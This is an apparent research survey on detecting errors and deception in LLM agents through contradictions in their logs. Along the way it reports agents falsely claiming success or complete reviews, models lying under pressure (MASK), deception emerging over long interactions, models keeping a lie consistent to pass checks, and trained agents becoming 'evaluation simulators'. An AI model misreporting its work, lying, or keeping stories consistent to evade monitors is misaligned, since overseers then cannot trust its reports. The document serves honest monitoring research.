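Suppose an agent's earlier beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the changes in its beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the slope is then about 0.6/√n for n independent updates, so it takes about 580 updates to distinguish a slope of 0.05 from zero at two standard errors. A single run may contain only a few beliefs that change often enough to measure, and changes within a run can share a cause. The tests are therefore better suited to comparing models, prompts or versions of an agent over many runs than to flagging a single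 run.

Pooling runs can also hide errors that cancel out. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's datasets, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal overall, but beliefs moved too much early on and too little later.

Coarse probabilities can also make a rational agent's beliefs appear to move too much. In one simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, rounding such an agent's beliefs to the nearest 10% raised the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction by about 9%. Verbal labels such as "almost certain" and "doubtful" are even coarser.

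### Coherent and wrong

An agent that never revises its probabilities passes both tests, because its slope, movement and reduction in uncertainty are all zero. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) shows that such steady beliefs can be very inaccurate. It had 12 models forecast the same events at several dates. Without research tools, their average Brier score stayed near 0.769. With tools, it improved from 0.670 to 0.606 as the events approached, mostly at the dates when the most new evidence had appeared.

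A stricter test compares each update with the correct one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) did this in strategic interactions where the researchers could calculate how far each observation should shift a belief. The models' updates matched the correct ones less well as the interactions went on. Few real tasks allow that calculation, because it requires knowing how likely each observation would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

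Wrong beliefs sometimes show up as incoherence. The agent with a 70% belief expects the good result 60% of the time. If good results actually come up only half the time, its average next belief is 65%, and over many such cases a monitor would see the beliefs fall predictably. The agent may have updated correctly on every result, but it started out too confident.

This only works if the agent responds to the evidence. In the migration run, the agent should have moved from 95% to about 2% after the backup error, but its note implies that it moved to 100%. Both tests use only the agent's probabilities, so this would register as an ordinary five-point rise. Comparing the note with the error message reveals the mistake. The agent's belief that the timestamps are in UTC stays at 100% throughout, which is also coherent.

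## How many agent failures leave a contradiction behind

The log of the migration run shows that the note about the backup is wrong, but not that the assumption about time zones is wrong. Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on which kind of error is more common. They had a language model read 95 failed runs in full and look for evidence against the error behind each failure.

### Evidence in 95 failed runs

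The runs came from multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. Most were from Who&When, the benchmark of failed runs that Rafi and colleagues used to test FALAT. For each run, a separate instance of Claude traced the failure back to its earliest cause. It then recorded whether anything in the log contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the run produced its failing output. It had to cite a specific step or line for each event so a reader could check it.

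In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained such evidence. The agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. For example, one agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

A monitor would often have had time to flag the error before the run failed. In 32 of the 68 runs, the log already contained the contrary evidence when the error first appeared. In the Who&When runs, the typical error began 18% of the way through, and the failure came after about another two-thirds of the run.

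In 29 runs (31%), an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that caused the problem, so the same loop returned in another form. An alarm that only prompts a retry may therefore achieve little. In the migration run, a useful alarm would have to make the agent withdraw "backup complete".

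Contrary evidence appeared in 90% of the failed runs by Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, and in 64% of those by CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task. One likely reason is that the Magentic-One runs were longer, with a median of 33 steps compared with 9, so there were more chances for contrary evidence to appear.

The causes of failure also differed. In 39% of the CaptainAgent runs, the trouble began when an agent made up a fact or result, compared with 7% of the Magentic-One runs. In another 20% of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave the other agents a garbled or different task instead of the real question. An invented fact may have no source yet contradict nothing in the log. Wang and colleagues judged that tracking where stored facts came from would have been the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 runs. A monitor that also flags unsupported claims might catch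 some failures that contain no contradiction.

In 55% of the runs behind the Magentic-One figure, a content filter stopped the coordinating model, and the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The interruption may have contributed to these failures as much as the agents' mistakes did.

The 72% figure also has broader limits. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well Claude's annotations agree with human ones. As a partial check, they compared the annotated starting point of each error with the decisive step that people had marked in Who&When, and the two were within one step in 59% of runs. All the tasks ran in sandboxes, most involved question answering or programming, and almost no action affected a shared system. The study also covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful runs contain similar evidence.

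Claude also had an easier job than a monitor would, because it knew the run had failed and was looking for evidence against one particular error. A monitor would have to pick out the important conflict from everything else in the log without knowing whether there was an error at all. The 72% is therefore closer to an upper bound on what a monitor would catch than to an estimate of it.

### When an agent announces success

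The final report is a natural place to start looking for contradictions, since the agent says there what it has done. Advani found large differences between settings in how often agents claimed success in failed runs.

| Setting | Failed runs in which the agent claimed success |
|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 45% |
| Retail customer service | 47% |
| Telecom customer service | 3% |
| AppWorld (tasks in email, payment, music and other apps) | 75.8% |

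In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check whether the agent's actions had worked. This may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only setting with such a check, and it had only 15 false successes. The AppWorld figure covers only runs that ended with an explicit report of success or failure, from two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Advani excluded two other designs that always reported success, because their reports carried no information.

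Across the customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani then used five language models to judge whether each customer-service task was complete. The best combination of judge and prompt reached an AUROC of only 0.640, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. The judges rated runs as more complete when they ended with confident wording such as "successfully", regardless of the outcome. The best result came from a prompt that left out the agent's final message.

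Simple classifiers that counted words and word pairs, or the commands an agent had used, did much better. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new customer-service tasks and 0.95 on new AppWorld tasks. Reviewing the 10% of customer-service runs that the classifier ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, and half of the reviewed runs would be false alarms. Reviewing the same number of runs using the best judge's ranking would find 13%.

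These classifiers learned from labeled runs, and they don't check whether a claim is true. But one pattern they found could be used without labels. On AppWorld, a strong sign of false success was a series of read-only commands followed by a claim that the task was done. If the task was to place an order, the claim contradicts the log, because reading data can't place an order. A short program could check for this. Advani gave GPT-4o the same rule as part of a checklist, but GPT-4o's AUROC on AppWorld was only 0.537.

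### Comparing each claim with the log

More recent work shows that language models can do far better when they check specific claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe FaithDetector, which they built on GPT-6 Astra. It breaks an agent's report into claims, compares each one with the log and cites the evidence for its verdict. They tested it on 2,356 claims that coding agents had made to real developers.

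| Method, both using GPT-6 Astra | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Asking "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" | 78.8% | 59.7% |

These rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector found roughly 420 of them, with about 40 false alarms. When asked the plain question, the same model found fewer than 290, with almost 80 false alarms, so the improvement came from how FaithDetector directed the comparison.

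FaithDetector's results aren't directly comparable with those of Advani's judges. Advani asked whether the task had succeeded and checked the answers against the final state of a database. Yang and colleagues asked whether the log supported each claim and checked the answers against those of people who read the same log. FaithDetector's score therefore measures its agreement with careful readers about what the log supports, and it could still accept a false claim that the log supports.

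The same study didn't select for failed runs, so it gives a rate for ordinary work. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support. Many of these reports also described real edits and passing tests, so an unfaithful report doesn't mean the whole task failed.

Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Only 13% misreported something the agent had observed or done. In one of these, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. A program could find this mistake by counting the files in the directory listing, which showed 10.

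Overstated success was far more common, at 69%, and often harder to detect. In one database migration, the agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered tables all had the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but for some tables its code stopped before the step that created the indexes. No error message contradicted the report, so a monitor would have had to work out from the code what it would do. Users noticed all 339 of these claims, so the mix may be different among claims they missed.

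### Saying too much and saying too little

Some false reports can be identified with very little interpretation. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, then checked the logs to see which files each had read. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. By that lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

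In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, which its own log contradicted. In another 27.5%, it neither claimed a full review nor mentioned the gap. A monitor that looks for false claims would miss these omissions because they don't contradict the log. To catch them, it would have to compare the log with the user's instructions.

How many misleading reports a check for false claims would catch depends on the model. In incomplete runs, Claude Fable 5's reports claimed a full review 74% of the time, and 2% of the time they neither claimed one nor disclosed that the review was incomplete. For Grok-4.6, the figures were 10% and 66%. The check would therefore catch nearly all of Fable 5's misleading reports but only about one in eight of Grok's.

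Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file.

Agents that control robots can also report success when the images they have already received show failure. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated and real robot arms. The two agents declared success in 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed attempts. A separate judge, given only the last camera images the agent had already received, recognized 70.2% of one agent's false claims and 80.9% of the other's. The agents had made most of these claims without taking another look.

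If a monitor could find the evidence in Wang and colleagues' runs as reliably as FaithDetector finds unfaithful claims, it would catch roughly 62% of the failures (0.72 × 0.87). Nobody has tested this, and the true figure would probably be lower because a mistaken belief in the middle of a plan is harder to find than a claim in a final report.

### Errors that stay the same

In 28% of the failed runs, the log contained no evidence against the error. The best study of errors that never produce a disagreement, *Too Consistent to Detect* by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), concerns single questions instead of agent runs. They take the answer a model gives when it always chooses the most likely next word, then ask the same question 15 more times with some randomness. They call a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others have the same meaning as the first, and an inconsistent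 error if any differs in meaning.

Larger models made fewer errors, mostly because they made fewer inconsistent ones. The table shows the results for Meta's Llama models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Model size (parameters) | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| 3 billion | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
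| 8 billion | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| 70 billion | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |

The share rose similarly for the Qwen models, from 7% at 3 billion parameters to 29% at 72 billion. These are all older models, so the trend may not continue in current ones. Tan and colleagues suggest that some of the errors come from misconceptions common on the web. For example, one model called aluminum the lightest widely used structural metal, as several websites do, but the correct answer is magnesium.

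They then tested four types of error detector. The first uses the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, and the second prompts the model to assess whether its answer is true. The third, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The fourth is a probe trained on the model's internal activations and labeled answers. The table gives AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA.

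| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Asking the model | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it was close to chance on self-consistent ones. Its AUROC on the latter ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across all the models and datasets. This is largely because Tan and colleagues defined self-consistent errors as those where every answer agreed, so a detector that measures disagreement can't pick them out. It can even do worse than chance, because a model's correct answers sometimes vary more than these errors do.

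The last row shows their remedy. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and another probe reads the second model's activations. The detector then combines the two probes' scores. This helps because different models often make different errors. None of the five other models tested repeated more than 28.7% of the self-consistent errors made by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Larger second models and those from another family helped most. But both probes need labeled answers for training, so this method isn't label-free, unlike sampling.

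### From repeated answers to one long run

Tan and colleagues asked each question afresh, but an agent can copy its own earlier notes, so claims within one run are probably even less likely to disagree than separate answers.

The 32% in the table doesn't predict the share of agent failures that leave no contradiction, because a long run contains tool results and the trivia questions did not. Many mistakes that look consistent with the rest of what the agent wrote conflict with something it observed, as the backup note does.

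The trivia results apply best to assumptions that the agent never tests. If an agent misunderstands a request, it may choose its actions, write its tests and interpret the results based on that misunderstanding. More steps then produce more observations, but not necessarily any that could expose the mistake. The same is true of false background beliefs, such as about what a setting does.

### Agreement between runs

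Running an agent several times could expose some errors that don't show in a single run. Mehta (2026) tested this with 8,000 runs in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, a paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using tools to search for and read short texts. Mehta measured how much the answers and the sequences of actions varied, and used this variation to predict whether the most common answer to a question was wrong.

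The AUROC was 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer measure in *GraphACM* (2026) averaged 0.811 on household, app and shopping tasks, but that paper also found failed runs that were highly consistent.

Disagreement was more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for correcting them. Requiring three runs to agree before answering raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the models, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini's accuracy barely changed. A majority vote of three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, because the agents often repeated their mistakes.

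In 5.5% to 10% of cases, depending on the model, the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions and most runs reached the wrong answer. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. Claude was the more accurate model, so this looks like the trend that Tan and colleagues found.

Coding tasks don't show the same pattern. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models try to fix each of 50 real software bugs five times. The table shows the number of bugs for which a model submitted a fix all five times and none passed the project's tests.

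| Model | Bugs with five failed fixes | Share of the model's unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 68% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 16% |

Here Llama, the weakest model, had the highest share, and Claude, the strongest, had one of the lowest. Gemini's share was low partly because it often submitted no fix at all. The measure is also looser than the one for trivia, because five fixes can fail in five different ways. Mehta argues that the agents mostly repeated the same misunderstanding, because the failed fixes for one bug resembled each other far more than fixes for different bugs. But any two attempts at the same bug are likely to change similar code, so this comparison probably overstates how often the agents repeated a mistake.

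A second model may also help less here than it did with trivia. Mehta's reported overlap implies that Llama 4 failed all five times on 17 of the 19 bugs that GPT-5 failed on every time, and all four models failed every attempt at 8 of the 50 bugs. Mehta didn't look for contrary evidence inside the failed runs, so a monitor that reads the logs might still catch some of these failures.

### Settled agents can be wrong

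An agent can also settle on an interpretation before it has gathered evidence that would change it. Mehta and Datta (2026) call this premature commitment in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, and they looked for signs of it in the network's activations. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions and measured how similar its activations were across the ten runs at step 4. On questions where the activations were more similar, the runs later varied less in length (correlation −0.35).

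The agent's activations were about as similar when it kept giving the same wrong answer as when it was usually right. Average similarity was 0.932 for the first group of questions and 0.903 for the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The relationship between similarity and run length also disappeared on hard questions. Much of that relationship arose because the runs had found the same texts, and once the researchers controlled for the wording of those texts, the remaining correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

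When the agent was told to commit to a strategy after step 3, its runs varied 28% less than when it received unrelated filler text of the same length, but it was no more accurate.

Mehta and Datta compared separate runs, so they never observed a single agent ignoring evidence that should have changed its conclusion. Their measure can show that an agent has settled, but not that it settled too soon. Showing that requires evidence the agent should have used, which Wang and colleagues looked for in their logs.

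### The backup and the timestamps

The backup error is typical of the failures that Wang and colleagues studied. The log already contained the evidence when the agent made the mistake, and the agent never mentioned it. Yang and colleagues would classify the error as a misreported check result, a type that made up only 6% of the 339 claims they classified. It is therefore easier to detect than most false statements in coding reports, which tend to exaggerate what real work has achieved.

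A test of the final result could miss it, though. If the new table were complete, a benchmark that checked only that table would count the migration as a success, even though the user wrongly believed there was a backup. A study of failed runs would then leave this run out.

The timestamp error belongs with the 28%. The agent's activations would probably show little sign of uncertainty, because it treats the times as UTC throughout. A second model might mark the assumption as doubtful, or might make it too, since software often stores times in UTC. A monitor could flag the assumption as unsupported, but an agent makes many unsupported assumptions in a long run, and most are harmless.

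The agent could easily check whether the timestamps are in UTC by comparing one with the known time of an event, such as when it added a record through the company's own software. If the two times were several hours apart, the log would contain evidence that the timestamps aren't in UTC, and a monitor could detect this error in the same way as the one about the backup.

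## Whether contradictions reveal deception

The error message at step 6 shows that the agent's note "backup complete" is wrong, but not why the agent wrote it. The agent may have misread the message, overlooked it or lied about it, and the log would look the same in all three cases.

### From a false claim to a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true. To show that an agent lied, a monitor therefore needs evidence about the agent's belief and intent as well as its words.

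| What the monitor wants to establish | What it needs | What the migration run offers |
|---|---|---|
| A claim is wrong | A reliable observation that conflicts with it | The error message at step 6 |
| The agent contradicted itself | Two of its own claims that can't both be true | Nothing, since the note and the final report agree |
| The agent believed its claim was false | Evidence of its belief when it made the claim | Only the fact that it had received the error message |
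| The agent meant to mislead | Evidence that it wanted somebody to believe the claim | Nothing |

If the agent's note and final report had contradicted each other, at least one would have been wrong, but the agent could have believed each when it wrote it. Conversely, an agent that believes the backup failed but reports success is lying, even if the error message came from a bug and the backup is fine. An agent can also mislead without saying anything false, for example by reporting only that it "ran the backup tool before the migration".

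An agent's actions can be evidence of what it believes. If the agent wrote "backup complete" and then spent five steps trying to copy the old table somewhere else, it probably didn't believe its own note. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule: a model believes whatever its context clearly shows, such as the result of a tool call. This makes training data easy to label, but it would automatically count the note at step 7 as a knowing falsehood. Many of the agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs never mentioned the contrary evidence they received, and some may have overlooked it.

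Evidence of intent usually requires an experiment. Suppose a company makes 200 copies of the agent just before its final report. It tells 100 copies that the report goes to a client who pays only for a safe migration, and the other 100 that it goes to an engineer who can easily repair any problem. If 40 copies in the first group and only 10 in the second falsely claim to have a backup, the audience affected the answer. Misreading the error message wouldn't explain the difference. This is better evidence about the agent's tendencies than about any one report, since about 10 of the 40 false claims would probably have occurred anyway.

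### Why deception might leave contradictions

Contradictions could reveal deception because a deceptive agent has to keep a fairly accurate account of the world to choose actions that work, and a false one for its reports. Over a long run, it has many chances to mix them up. Its tools also add observations that the agent didn't write, and the false account has to fit those too.

MASK tests a simple version of this idea by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake. Each example concerns a fact with a checkable answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test works as follows:

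1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, for example in a press statement.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. For yes/no facts, it also answers two related questions.
3. A judge reduces each reply to a definite value, or records that the reply doesn't commit to one.
4. A program compares the values.

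MASK counts a model's answer under pressure as a lie if it differs from the model's answers to neutral questions and those neutral answers agree with each other. It doesn't count a lie if the model avoids the question under pressure or gives inconsistent neutral answers. One group of examples has no neutral questions because the prompt states the facts.

A separate accuracy score compares the neutral answer with the truth. Only this score needs an answer key, so the honesty score is label-free in the sense used here. A model with false beliefs can get a perfect honesty score if it reports them faithfully.

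### What MASK found

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Lied | Answered honestly | Neutral answer was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |

In the remaining cases, the model was evasive or had no consistent belief. The headline honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so it counts these cases as honest. The small Llama model scores highest of the four because it rarely gave answers that could be compared. When it did, it lied 49% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude.

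*The MASK Benchmark* found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The negative correlation weakened when the researchers excluded examples on which a model had no belief. In a post announcing the paper, they wrote that they were confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

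Sampling one answer per prompt understates how many prompts can lead a model to lie. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet received each pressure prompt ten times, it lied at least once on 42.1% of the examples.

Some later models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, Claude Sonnet 4 has an honesty score of 95.3% when it reasons before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82.1% with such reasoning and 72.3% without it. GPT-4o scores 60.1%, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scores 44.5%. These scores count evasive answers and missing beliefs as not lying, and these cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of each model's results.

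Developers also use the test. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses it to measure deception and reports that training the model to be honest made it lie less often. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a section on a version called MASK-Rectified.

### What MASK takes for granted

The automatic judge is a source of error. Its verdicts matched the researchers' own labels 86.4% of the time on 150 examples. In a separate check, the researchers used a follow-up meant to remove the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest.

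MASK also doesn't measure intent. Ren and colleagues infer it from the situations they wrote, in which a false answer could plausibly mislead somebody. But according to Scale Labs, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of the disinformation prompts, directly ask the model to take a position that contradicts its beliefs. A model that writes a false press release on request isn't deceiving its user, though it may help to deceive the public.

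The comparison works only if the neutral answer is honest. A model that tells the same lie in both conversations would pass. This is especially concerning if developers train models on the score, because a model can raise its score either by telling the truth under pressure or by giving the same false answer when there is no pressure.

The test would be harder to apply to an agent in the middle of a task. In MASK, the pressure comes from one prompt, which the researchers can leave out. In the migration run, it might come from a deadline, the user's instructions or the agent's own earlier claim of success. A monitor could remove that material from a copy of the agent's context and question the copy, but the copy might then lack the information it needs to answer.

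### Deception across many turns

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for deception that develops over a long interaction. In its simulation, a model works as a consultant for a startup and completes 14 linked tasks, such as analyzing user research and planning a product launch. A second model supervises it and can ask for up to three attempts at each task. Each task has a 50% chance of an event that adds pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless they receive a report within two weeks.

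Afterwards, a third model, the auditor, reads the whole run and decides whether each attempt is deceptive. It classifies any deception as false information, concealment or evasion, and rates its severity. The auditor is instructed to look for facts that the consultant states inconsistently, false claims to have followed a rule, and late corrections that suggest the consultant had detected the problem earlier.

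The researchers ran 20 simulations with each of 11 models. For four models, they also had the auditor judge after seeing only the single step that followed an event.

| Model | Deceptive attempts, whole run in view | With a single step in view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Grok 4 | 29.7% | |
| o4-mini | 31.3% | |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.5% | 31.1% |
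| o3 | 41.4% | |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.3% | |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65.2% | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% | |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Seeing the whole run raised the rate by 7.1 percentage points on average. Xu and colleagues conclude that some deception is visible only across many turns. In one case, a supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to cite its documents more precisely. Gemini replied that it had "internalized" the requirement but kept making the same mistake, and neither the reply nor the faulty citation looks deceptive alone.

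However, an auditor that reads more text also has more chances to raise a false alarm, and the researchers didn't check whether the additional verdicts were correct. Human experts checked only the auditor that saw the whole run. Three experts labeled 155 attempts from ten runs, and their agreement with the auditor had a Cohen's kappa of 0.732, where 1 is perfect agreement. In another review, an expert spent three hours on a single run of 16 attempts and disagreed with the auditor once, about a threshold that the auditor called fabricated and the expert considered a reasonable proposal.

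### How the simulation supplies the intent

The auditor is supposed to report deception only when the consultant plausibly meant to mislead for advantage. Since the events create such an advantage, Xu and colleagues treat any deviation related to them as strategic rather than accidental. That assumption is reasonable for one run, in which the consultant inflated a figure tenfold and cited a false formula to justify it, but it is less convincing for smaller errors.

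Some of the verdicts also depend on a rule specific to the simulation. Consultants may use only the startup's internal files, and the auditor counts unlabeled outside information as false. A model can therefore be judged deceptive for adding a correct fact from its general knowledge. Models that needed more attempts to satisfy the supervisor also had higher deception rates (correlation 0.72). The researchers suggest that weaker models are more tempted to deceive, but an auditor that mistakes poor work for deception would produce the same pattern.

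A better test of intent is to change the pressure and keep the event otherwise the same. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 20.7% at low pressure to 47.8% at critical pressure. GPT-4o's rose from 45.8% to 64.7% at high pressure, then fell to 50.6% at critical pressure, although its figures are too uncertain to support much of a conclusion about the pattern. Mistakes unrelated to the incentive would be about equally common at every level. But the auditor also knew the pressure level, and its instructions allowed it to count vague postponement as concealment when an event was urgent. It may therefore have judged the agents more strictly as the pressure rose.

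The rates also depend on the setting. o4-mini's rate was 31.3% as a startup consultant and 55.7% in a second simulation, about organizing a hackathon. In both simulations, the models only wrote text and couldn't run tools, so the study doesn't test whether an auditor would notice a false report of a tool's output, the case where a log should help most.

### Models that keep their story straight

The first argument against the method is that a good liar avoids contradictions. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2025) tested models that were told to deceive and to maintain the deception throughout a conversation. The models answered 600 trivia, translation and math questions. If a model gave a false answer to a question it could normally answer correctly, the researchers gave it an unrelated task and then a follow-up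 question. For trivia, the follow-up reworded the first question. For translation and math, the model had to work out what else would be true if its false answer were right.

When GPT-4o deceived again, up to 87.61% of its follow-up answers were consistent with the first deception. This figure excludes conversations in which it exposed the deception by returning to the truth, so the share of all its deceptions that remained unexposed after the follow-up was lower.

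OpenAI's o1 deceived again in 91.12% of follow-ups, and 75.36% of those answers were consistent with its first answer. It therefore maintained a consistent deception in about 69% of cases (0.9112 × 0.7536), and a consistency check could have exposed the other 31%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B deceived again in only 7% to 8% of follow-ups, and about half of those answers were consistent, so at most 5% of their deceptions would have passed the check.

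These results support the method for weak deceivers and undermine it for strong ones. All the models date from 2024, and current ones are probably better at keeping track of what they have said. The conversations were short, with just one follow-up, and only the models' own words could contradict them. An agent that lies about a backup also has to keep its story consistent with every later folder listing and error message.

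### What interviews with people suggest

Police officers and judges often treat changes in a suspect's story as a sign of lying. The psychologists Granhag and Strömwall questioned this in *Repeated Interrogations* (1999), proposing what became known as the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. Liars try to remember and repeat their earlier story, while truth-tellers try to remember the event itself. Human memory reconstructs events a little differently each time, dropping some details and adding others, so honest accounts can vary as much as false ones, or more.

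Later work mostly supports this. In *The Inconsistent Suspect* (2014), Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag reviewed research on several kinds of consistency, including agreement between one person's repeated statements, between different suspects' statements, and between a statement and other evidence. They found that consistency between repeated statements was a poor guide to honesty, and that comparing statements with evidence was more promising.

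The reason for the hypothesis doesn't directly apply to language-model agents, because they can reread their earlier words, so an honest agent can repeat itself as exactly as a dishonest one. But the practical lesson is similar, because an honest agent also revises its claims for legitimate reasons, while a dishonest one may have a reason to keep them fixed.

Comparing a statement with evidence detects deception best if the speaker doesn't know about the evidence. Suppose the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on a briefcase. If they mention the prints at once, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for touching the briefcase. If they first ask the suspect to describe the day, a guilty suspect may avoid mentioning the briefcase or deny having seen it, which conflicts with the prints. An innocent suspect has less reason to hide having touched it.

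Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested this approach in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006). Each of 82 police trainees interviewed a different mock suspect. Trainees who had learned when to reveal the evidence judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others. Bond and DePaulo's review *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) found a similar average to the untrained group's, with people judging truths and lies correctly about 54% of the time.

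People do about as badly with AI systems when they have no independent evidence. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) had visitors to an Italian science festival question two AI agents, one of which had permission to lie. The visitors identified the deceptive agent in 56.6% of 415 games. Asking both agents the same questions was popular but didn't clearly help. Visitors succeeded in 52.8% of games that included questions about specific facts, such as timestamps, and in 59.5% of games that didn't. Both agents knew the facts of the case equally well, and the visitors had no records to check the answers against.

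In the same games, a simple classifier identified the deceptive agent from its style 75.6% of the time. The deceptive agent hedged more and asked more questions in return. Those habits may be specific to GPT-4.1, the model behind both agents, and developers could probably train them away. Conflicts with an independent record are harder to remove by changing an agent's style.

### What the impossibility result proves

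A consistent liar is hard to catch, so developers might instead try to train an agent to be honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on such training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Latent knowledge here means the agent's knowledge about things that the people questioning it can't observe.

They call an answer y to a question about Y honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

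P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

where P_A is probability according to the agent's own model of the world. An honest agent thus gives its best guess, even if it is wrong.

Suppose developers train an agent to report whether backups work, and they check its answers by looking for a backup file. Every file they find during training happens to be usable, so an agent can get full marks either by reporting whether the backup works or by reporting whether the developers will find a file. These two kinds of agent behave differently only when a file exists but is corrupt. The honest agent then reports a problem, while the other reports that the backup works, because that is what the developers would conclude. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an evaluation simulator.

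They prove two main results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator. An honest agent would lose marks whenever the evaluator was wrong.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. Perfect feedback doesn't rule it out.

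"Robustly capable" means the agent always behaves in the best way for its objective, even when circumstances change. The proofs also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes, and that the questions are only about the values of variables.

The second result covers training methods that are indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning they can't favor an honest agent over a dishonest one when both do equally well in training. It shows that such methods can't guarantee honesty, but not how often they fail. It doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internals or otherwise favor honest agents.

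### Does the result cover consistency tests?

The theorem can cover contradiction checks when developers use them for training. A reward for consistent answers depends only on the agent's behavior, and an evaluation simulator can earn it as easily as an honest agent. In the backup example, the simulator would say "the backup works" every time, in different words and at different steps. Unless the two agents receive different rewards somewhere in training, the general form of the theorem applies, and training may produce either one.

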